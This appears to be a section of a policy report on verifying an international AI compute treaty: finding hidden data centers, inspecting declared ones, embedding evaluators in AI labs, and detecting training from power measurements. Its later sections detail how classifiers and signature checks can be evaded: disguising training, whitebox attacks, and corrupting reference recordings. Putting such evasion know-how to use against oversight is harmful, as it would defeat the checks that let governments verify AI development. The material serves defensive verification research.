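If some chips are unaccounted for after the count, the verifier has to look for the buildings that contain them. Satellites are the obvious first tool, since a state can use them without anyone's permission.

An ordinary satellite photograph shows only the outside of a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what to look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better:

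- a very large hall, often with a pale, flat roof
- an electrical substation, though in hot countries this may be indoors
- rows of backup generators beside the hall
- cooling towers with large round fans, or box-shaped chillers

A warehouse can be as large, but usually has only trucks and loading areas around it. The report focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack these features.

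Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment makes these sites recognizable. A 10-megawatt site fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Sites below 10 megawatts have cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like this |
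|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Standard air conditioning on a 12-meter container | About 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The figure of 10 megawatts rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study cannot establish a lower limit and intelligence agencies may do better.

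How much compute a developer could hide also depends on the chips, because satellite images show a site's cooling, which reflects how much power the site uses. A site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 if it used the Huawei chips at Horinger. As chips become more efficient, a developer can fit more compute into a building that attracts no attention.

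Thermal images also help show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 meters and, in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, advertises them as a way to detect when a data center goes live. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared particularly promising for finding disguised data centers, because they give off so much heat that it is hard to mask.

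But a thermal image doesn't show what is producing the heat. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to offer the same service for steel and cement plants. Cryptocurrency mines also run racks of hot computers day and night. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, the roof of a 2,000-square-meter building covers about 160 pixels, which is enough to show that it is warm. The smallest site that analysts could single out in a thermal image is therefore probably about the same size as in an ordinary photograph.

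### What open researchers have found

Epoch AI has shown that a small team can find data centers using public information. It usually starts with a news report, a company statement or a building permit, then looks for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's methodology.

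The resulting records can be quite detailed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s, and cost $9 billion. It also lists four types of Google chip that the analysts think the site uses. The analysts are much less sure who uses the chips, and mark their answer, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

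Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centers can be found because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. The group is more cautious about smaller ones, acknowledging in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Satellite images can also expose false or outdated statements. The Federation of American Scientists' report compared images of Colossus in Memphis and a site in the United Arab Emirates with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. It concludes that official timelines, permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

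This evidence is a weaker guide to whether inspectors could find a secret state project. Most of the sites that Epoch AI has found belong to companies that apply for permits, announce their investments and make no effort to hide. In Mississippi, the analysts knew which county to search and what the company's buildings looked like, but treaty inspectors might have to search all of China. At the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists gives, about $15 per square kilometer, a single set of images of the country would cost roughly $140 million. A government could afford that, but examining the images and visiting thousands of suspicious buildings would be harder.

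Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because they do not readily show how many chips a building contains, what type they are, or how much power they use. In its report, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see the chips, but considers the images useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The Federation's case seems stronger for finding undeclared sites, because the images need only give inspectors a reason to visit a building, where they can count the chips.

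### What electricity data can show

Chips in a data center run day and night, so the site draws high, steady power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Someone with access to a utility's records could search for this pattern.

Koopmanschap and Barten again put the practical limit at around 10 megawatts, where a customer stands out to the utility. Even at that size, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals could be mistaken for data centers. So could cryptocurrency mines, which can draw 75 megawatts each on average, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. A 1-megawatt data center looks to the utility like a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with many refrigerators, and a 100-kilowatt one is among millions of similar customers.

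False leads are not a serious problem if inspectors can check them. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter in a country to make sure none has become a secret data center. Such visits are feasible for a few hundred large sites, but not for a million small ones.

A more serious problem is that the records belong to the country under suspicion, which could falsify its electricity statistics to hide a data center. Outsiders have some ways to check. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth and concluded that the growth figures might be exaggerated. This method works for a national economy, but a hidden 10-megawatt site would be too small to show up in national statistics.

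A site with its own generators would not appear in the grid's records, but large gas turbines are visible in satellite images and need fuel. Power lines are visible too. A state could bury them, but Scher and colleagues argue that the digging would take a long time and satellites would see it. A state that hides a large site from one kind of monitoring may therefore expose it to another.

### Customs and financial records

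Trade records can reveal chips before anyone installs them. Epoch AI, for example, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

At $25,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for at most 128,000 H100s, and fewer if it also had to cover the rest of each server. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that chips were hidden. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where the goods were made and the other where they were last loaded. Many servers also contain no AI chips.

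Banks could report unusual payments, as they already do for suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. They also warn that a buyer can hide behind shell companies.

Sales records can in principle reveal chip purchases of any size, since every legal sale leaves an invoice, but in practice they work best for large ones. The chips for a cluster of 10,000 H100s cost about $250 million, which is hard to overlook, while 16 H100s cost no more than some machine tools. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 1,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16.

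Chips made and used in the same country are the main blind spot. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center crosses no border, and a state-owned bank may handle the payment. The verifier therefore depends on monitoring the factory to track these chips.

### Insiders and intelligence services

People may be the best source of information about small sites, because they can report what satellites can't see. A data center needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians, chip suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal that it exists.

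The chance that someone does depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then

1 − (1 − 0.005)^number of people

If each person who knew about a hidden site independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent with 200 people but under 10 percent with 20. These numbers are only an illustration, and assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so one person's silence makes the others' silence more likely. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as ready to use but of "unclear effectiveness", because they depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

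Rewards and protection could encourage whistleblowers. A US program for reporting financial fraud pays them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case Wasil and colleagues describe, three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. An engineer in a secret military project faces quite different risks and may not be able to contact a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff do not have to initiate contact.

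Rewards also attract false reports. Some informants will be mistaken, and others may lie for money or because of a grudge against their employer. A verifier would need evidence beyond one person's word before demanding entry to a military base.

Intelligence services can also use intercepted messages, stolen documents and their own agents. Technical methods have limits. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so nobody can intercept it from outside. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm that an underground site exists, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

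### Would a hidden project be found?

Scher and colleagues say that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They think that no large secret government data centers existed in 2025, but that states might build some once they recognize what is at stake.

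Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at nearly the same figures for sites that nobody is trying to hide. They think a state that actively conceals a site could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents there, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say little research exists on concealment, so this range is very uncertain.

The doubts deserve more weight than the successes of open researchers might suggest, because a treaty violator would be a government with experience in keeping military secrets. It could prepare for satellites, electricity records and informants all at once, and adding more detection methods helps less when the same government is working to defeat each of them. But the violator would have to keep the project hidden for as long as it lasts, and a single photograph, invoice or defector may be enough to start an inspection.

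Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, this balance favors the verifier. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to go undetected for more than three years to complete a banned run. A site with 100,000 could finish in four months, but it would need about 100 megawatts of power and billions of dollars' worth of chips, and would leave many more traces.

Under MIRI's cap, a cheater would have the advantage over outside observers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is probably too small for satellites to identify, and it could complete a banned run in 12 days. Enforcement would depend on counting chips, on governments searching their own territory, and on each side being able to check that the other's searches were honest.

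The first months would be the riskiest. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix to it, Scher and colleagues expect full registration to take longer. They expect that states could register clusters with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100. They do not expect the smallest clusters, those with 16, to be registered until the second year. By then, a cluster of 100 that had escaped the search could have completed several banned runs.

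## What could inspectors learn inside a declared data center?

Once a state has registered a cluster, inspectors can visit to check whether the building matches the declaration. They can establish fairly reliably how many AI chips it contains, how the chips are connected and how much power they use. To learn what the chips are calculating, inspectors also need measurements of the chips' activity, or access to the company's records and staff.

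*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who define four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider the highest level not yet feasible. It includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Inspectors could therefore start work soon, but the methods for catching a state that tries to deceive them are not ready.

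### A visit, step by step

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100 chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and says that the site does only inference.

| Step | What inspectors can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the building with its plans | It has no undeclared halls or rooms | Whether there are AI chips among the ordinary servers |
| Count and identify the chips | The number and type of chips | What the chips are calculating |
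| Read the power meters | There is no large undeclared load | Which calculations used the power |
| Trace the network | How many chips can work on one training run | Whether a small group of chips is training by itself |
| Fit seals and cameras | Nobody moves or alters equipment between visits | What software the operator runs on it |
| Return without warning | The site looks the same when nobody has prepared it | What the chips did before the inspectors arrived |

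Inspectors look at the building first because a declared data center is a good place to hide more chips. The power, cooling and staff that might reveal a secret site are already expected there. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden rooms, which inspectors could do by comparing the floor plan with the building's outside dimensions and following the power cables to where they end.

Next they count the chips. Wasil and colleagues would give each chip a unique identifier that inspectors compare with the declared inventory, which also stops an operator from showing the same chips at two sites. Since opening every server would take a long time, Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample. If the operator has secretly moved some servers elsewhere, the chance of noticing is approximately

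1 − (1 − share of servers opened)^(number of servers missing)

If 13 of the 1,250 servers were missing, along with their 104 chips, inspectors who opened 50 servers would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one gap. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to open about 260. Post-training on those 104 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in under two weeks, so a strict agreement needs the larger sample. If prosecutors are right that replica servers passed US inspections in the Megaspeed case, inspectors should also switch the servers on and run a short calculation to check whether their chips are as fast as real H100s.

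Inspectors can check the count against the power meters. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site should draw no more than about 14 megawatts. A reading of 17 megawatts would leave 3 megawatts unexplained, enough for some 2,000 undeclared H100s. But 13 extra servers would add only 1 percent to the site's power use, which inspectors could easily mistake for extra cooling on a warm day.

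The network determines how many chips can work together. Slow cabling between groups of chips could block training but still allow inference. During training, the groups must repeatedly exchange their calculated updates to the model's weights, while a group doing inference mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

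If the slow connection carries 10 megabytes per second, a group of chips that writes 100,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, uses 4 percent of it. If the same group takes part in training a model with 100 billion weights, it has to send about 200 gigabytes at every step, which takes five and a half hours over the same connection. Ten thousand steps would take more than six years. Training methods that exchange less data, or do so less often, would shorten this time.

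The group of 128 chips can also train a model on its own. At the speed assumed for hidden clusters, it would pass MIRI's post-training cap in nine days and its training cap in three months, but would take about 250 years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Slow cabling therefore protects well against frontier-sized runs but poorly against the smaller runs that the draft treaty also bans. Enforcing a stricter cap would require smaller groups.

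Before leaving, the inspectors fit seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a rack, though it does not stop them, and its unique number makes it hard to replace unnoticed. Scher and colleagues cite the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent. Servers are harder to seal than stored nuclear material because technicians have to open them for repairs. An inspector would have to attend each repair or review the footage afterward. Baker and colleagues note that data centers already have security cameras, and propose tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site.

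The cameras and seals matter because even surprise visits miss a lot. Inspectors who came at random times, once a month on average, would have only a one-in-three chance of arriving during any particular 12-day period. Wasil and colleagues describe two alternatives, which are permanent on-site inspectors and "challenge" inspections made at short notice when a suspicion arises. Permanent teams have a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that meat plants in the United States may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Such teams would be feasible for a few hundred large data centers but not for thousands of server rooms.

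An operator could pass all these checks and still train a forbidden model on the declared chips and cabling, if that network could support the training run. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips logged their activity. A more intrusive proposal builds on similar logs that AI companies already keep for their own purposes.

### Whole-lab inspection

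*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers on August 5, 2026, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centers, question employees and examine the hardware. They would also be able to read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of how it uses its chips. The essay calls this whole-lab inspection and credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

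Much of the monitoring equipment is already in place. According to the essay, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and constantly log experiments and the jobs staff submit to the chips. Inspectors would need permission to read these records, and could use AI agents to search them for signs of a violation.

With this access, inspectors could check compliance with the rules on AI-led research that data center monitoring is worst at verifying. They could list the jobs that use the most compute and find out which are meant to make AI more capable. They could see how long AI agents work without supervision, how much inference the company uses internally and whether an AI has started a training run. To check a limit on post-training, they could look at which skills the training data teaches and measure how much the model improved.

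The essay claims that none of this needs new technology, which seems right as far as gathering evidence goes. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that more access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. The essay accepts that devices for checking workloads without revealing secrets are not yet robust against a hostile state. Its proposal avoids waiting for them by giving up most of the secrecy. Whether the evidence would be good enough depends on how well the proposal withstands three objections.

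**Logs can be incomplete or false.** The inspected company writes them, and Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the likely ways to cheat. The essay proposes combining logs with physical access and interviews, so that a cheater would have to fake consistent evidence across all three. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only 4 percent of a month's computing at a site with 10,000 chips, so the logs have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time to rule one out.

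A false label is harder to catch. If the company records a training run as inference for customers, the hours still add up, so an inspector has to open that particular job and understand the code. AI agents could open far more jobs than people could. The essay suggests using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones, but the company's own would be a poor choice because a company that falsifies its logs could also tamper with the agents that read them.

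**The state can put pressure on staff.** An engineer whose government wants a project kept quiet may lie to a foreign inspector or avoid the subject. The essay does not answer this directly, but it relies on inspectors seeing the work for themselves and argues that a state would struggle to keep a secret project safe from spies and saboteurs. Seeing the work is a persuasive answer for projects at the inspected company, but it doesn't help if the government moves a few of the best researchers to an organization that has never registered as an AI developer, another kind of evasion that Wasil and colleagues describe. Inspectors would have to find that organization by looking for its chips, as the essay also proposes.

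**Secrets would leak.** Inspectors would see the training methods that companies most want to protect. The essay replies that these secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. States can also bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before it arrives. On this view, a country that raced ahead would lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

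This reply is weaker than the others. Theft is uncertain and takes time, while an inspector with full access could read everything on the first day. The leak could also undermine the agreement, because if both countries learn each other's best algorithms, each needs less compute for a given capability, and a cap on compute restrains them less.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between states. The nearest working examples are at Anthropic and OpenAI, which have voluntarily let in outside evaluators. When Amodei proposed this in September 2026, he compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

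On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

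The first large report from this work tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is what a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would have to restrict. METR took no payment and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

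METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. If a treaty had limited progress to 1.5 times the earlier rate, evaluators with eleven weeks of deep access could not have said confidently whether Anthropic was complying.

Outsiders also have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

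In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is still there because Anthropic wants it to be, however, so the criticism about authority still holds.

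OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. METR, for example, is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this is not the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

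Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A treaty inspector could hardly accept this limit on reporting what employees say, because an employee's account may be the first and only sign of a violation.

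More than 100 researchers and other signatories had asked for stronger terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and secure funding even when their findings are unflattering. Under their terms, companies could redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or intellectual property. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little unless their findings influence decisions.

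Even with ideal access, evaluators would lack a clear standard to apply. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty if the agreement limited dangerous capabilities, but an easier task if it limited the number of chips or FLOP.

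### Why a rival's inspectors are different

A company that invites an evaluator chooses whom to admit, agrees on what they may examine and can end the arrangement. It also has reasons to cooperate, since a favorable report reassures customers and governments, and a critical one may reveal a danger the company wants to fix. The evaluator can usually assume that the company uses the same records it hands over.

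A state that has decided to cheat on the agreement can order several companies to keep false records, coach their staff and prepare a building before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore need enough expertise and time to find what the host is trying to hide, and a right of entry that the host can't withdraw when they get close to finding it.

The host would also risk exposing secrets to a rival state. METR does not build frontier models, and Anthropic can redact sensitive details before other developers see a report. An inspector from a rival state, however, reports to a government that may want to use those details, and redacting the report would not undo what the inspector has already seen. Outsiders may also try to steal what inspectors learn. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had tried to reach its internal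 data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A verification body with records from every leading AI company would be a much more valuable target.

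## Can power measurements tell training from inference?

Power measurements can usually distinguish training from inference if the operator isn't trying to disguise it. In tests on one to eight chips, researchers have distinguished training from other work with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. Disguised training is harder to recognize, and the evidence that the method works for a whole data center comes from simulations.

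Power measurement is attractive because the verifier can own the meter, whereas logs and software belong to the company under inspection. Chips draw power whenever they calculate, and a sensor around a cable can record that draw without reading the model or its data.

### Why the traces differ

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power use briefly drops. Inference needs only the forward pass.

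Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference. A verifier can't rely on this ratio alone, because a busy chip may be answering more requests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 configurations of non-training work. In 35 percent of them, the balance between calculation and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore look mainly at how power changes over time.

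The rhythm should be much stronger when many chips train one model together, because they all calculate at the same time and then exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimate that this cycle repeats about once per second and that power falls by roughly 30 percent during each exchange. Scher and Thiergart note that power use swung by tens of megawatts while Meta trained Llama 3.

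During inference, reading a prompt keeps the chip's calculating units busy, while writing the answer depends more on the speed of its memory. Users' requests arrive irregularly and servers regroup them at every step, so power draw usually has no steady rhythm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of cloud data centers, which found that training's synchronized peaks left only about 3 percent headroom below the equipment's maximum power, while inference left about 21 percent.

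### Two ways to judge a recording

A classifier learns how training and inference differ from labeled examples of both, then uses those differences to label new recordings. A signature check is built only from examples of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match them.

A verifier can prepare a classifier on its own chips, but the classifier then has to work on the operator's chips. For a signature check, inspectors instead record the power use of the permitted work on the operator's chips beforehand. A cheater then has to make training look like that particular work, which is harder than making it look unlike training. Scher and Thiergart proposed such signatures in 2024, but they expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the verifier.

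### What classifiers can detect

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier judged 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches correctly. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the stretches without training, so a verifier who acted on every flag would respond to almost 90 false ones per chip per day. On a type of chip it had not learned from, its accuracy was at least 99.4 percent.

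Over five rounds, the researchers then invented new ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. It learned to recognize every disguise it had seen. Against unfamiliar ones, it detected 92 percent on average, but only 43 to 87 percent when the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

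Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with such inside knowledge a "disaster scenario for governance". A forum post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, replies that verifiers should expect such an evader from the start. The post is right in the case of a treaty, because the evader would be a state with an intelligence service, and it might insist on examining the verifier's software before allowing it into its data centers.

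The operator could also falsify chip readings, because they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware will prevent this.

An outside sensor avoids the problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and of 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55 percent. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, so a simpler sensor might be enough.

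Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. After learning from three of the disguises, the classifier detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time for all but the hardest disguise. It detected that one in only 48 to 88 percent of recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the drop in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect a new one.

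Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent on the four models with reported figures. At the upper end, a run would take more than three times as long. This would be a serious burden for a frontier-sized run, but a cheater with thousands of chips could still finish a run at MIRI's limit within weeks.

### A check that learns only permitted work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier test of a signature check using outside sensors and ran one. Kimpson again used a current probe on one H200, and recorded 23.4 hours of current with a model of just 168 million parameters (weights).

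The permitted activities were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program learned from recordings of only these activities. It scores each five-second stretch by how unusual it looks, and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed a threshold. Overlapping stretches start every second, so an alarm can come quickly.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among permitted inference. Four ran past the end of a recording, and the check detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of those began. For the rest, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds. All of these episodes used the same kind of disguise. In earlier recordings with five kinds, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches with training.

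There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of six an hour during inference.

An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, so inspectors would still have to find out what caused each alarm.

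A classifier trained on data from the same chip also detected all 188 episodes. The signature check's main advantage is that it needs no examples of forbidden work, which matters because classifiers may not transfer well to new recordings. When Kimpson applied two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings, the one that had learned from disguised training mistook all prompt reading for training, and the other completely missed one hidden run.

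### When the reference recording is faulty

The weak point of a signature check is its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the program what is normal and another to set the alarm threshold:

threshold = the score that 95 percent of the second set stays below

If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity and it is missing from both sets, the program classifies it as unusual and raises an alarm whenever it occurs. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors at least know that something is wrong.

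If the activity is missing only from the first set, the check can fail without warning. The program still gives the activity high scores for being unusual, but those scores raise the threshold, so hidden training falls below it too.

| Reference | Hidden episodes | Permitted work | Does the verifier get a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all permitted work in the first set | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | No fault to report |
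| Includes only the writing of answers | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 | In alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time | Yes |
| Same, but with idle time in the second set | All 188 missed | No alarms | No |

An operator could also deliberately corrupt the reference by training a model while the inspectors are recording. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. This completely hid one of the disguised runs and caused no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip runs while they record.

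Inspectors can also test the monitor by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all such training, while the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent, so a single test would have revealed the fault. But the test did not reveal the fault in the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its reference, which missed the disguised run but still flagged more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training. The training used in the test has to resemble the disguised training that inspectors are worried about, so they need examples of it after all.

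A reference also has to cover ordinary variation. A reference made from about four minutes of a single session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days, while the full reference, recorded over several days, flagged less than 1 percent. A real data center runs many models and changes them often, and inspectors would need recordings of each new kind of work. Kimpson did not test how quickly the amount of recording needed would grow.

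### Measuring a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive at a site with 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether one meter on the building's power supply could instead detect the regular pattern in power use that training produces. They simulated the power use because real measurements of whole facilities are proprietary.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so the detector uses a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its frequency changes. With false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second.

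Only one of the eight types of disguise tested often defeated the method. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. By combining evidence over a full day, the verifier could catch 87 percent of these runs while wrongly accusing about one innocent operator in a thousand. Most of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped however long the verifier watched. In a small real training experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more compute to produce an equally good model.

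A day may also be too long to wait for detection. Even if the disguise nearly doubled the time needed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach MIRI's limit in less than six hours. In the simulation, a quarter of runs disguised this way were still undetected by then.

The simulations do not show whether a building meter could detect smaller hidden runs. The simulated hidden run always accounted for at least a fifth of the AI load, but at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a month-long banned run needs only 4 percent of the chips. The meter also can't be used to distinguish a banned run from a smaller one that the treaty allows.

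Sources other than training can produce similar power rhythms. Some batch inference runs in regular cycles, and the power-management system on one Nvidia chip also produced a regular cycle. Data centers may install energy storage to protect the grid, which could also smooth out the rhythm of training. The verifier could then place another meter between the storage and the chips.

### How much computing could a meter miss?

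Recognizing training is a different task from measuring how much computing a data center has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power measurements alone give a poor estimate of the amount of computing, because the energy used per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the numerical precision of the calculations.

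Even if the verifier knows the precision, the declared work might use twice as much energy in one case as in another. The verifier has to accept the higher figure as possible, which leaves spare energy for undeclared work:

most hidden work = (highest plausible energy − lowest plausible energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

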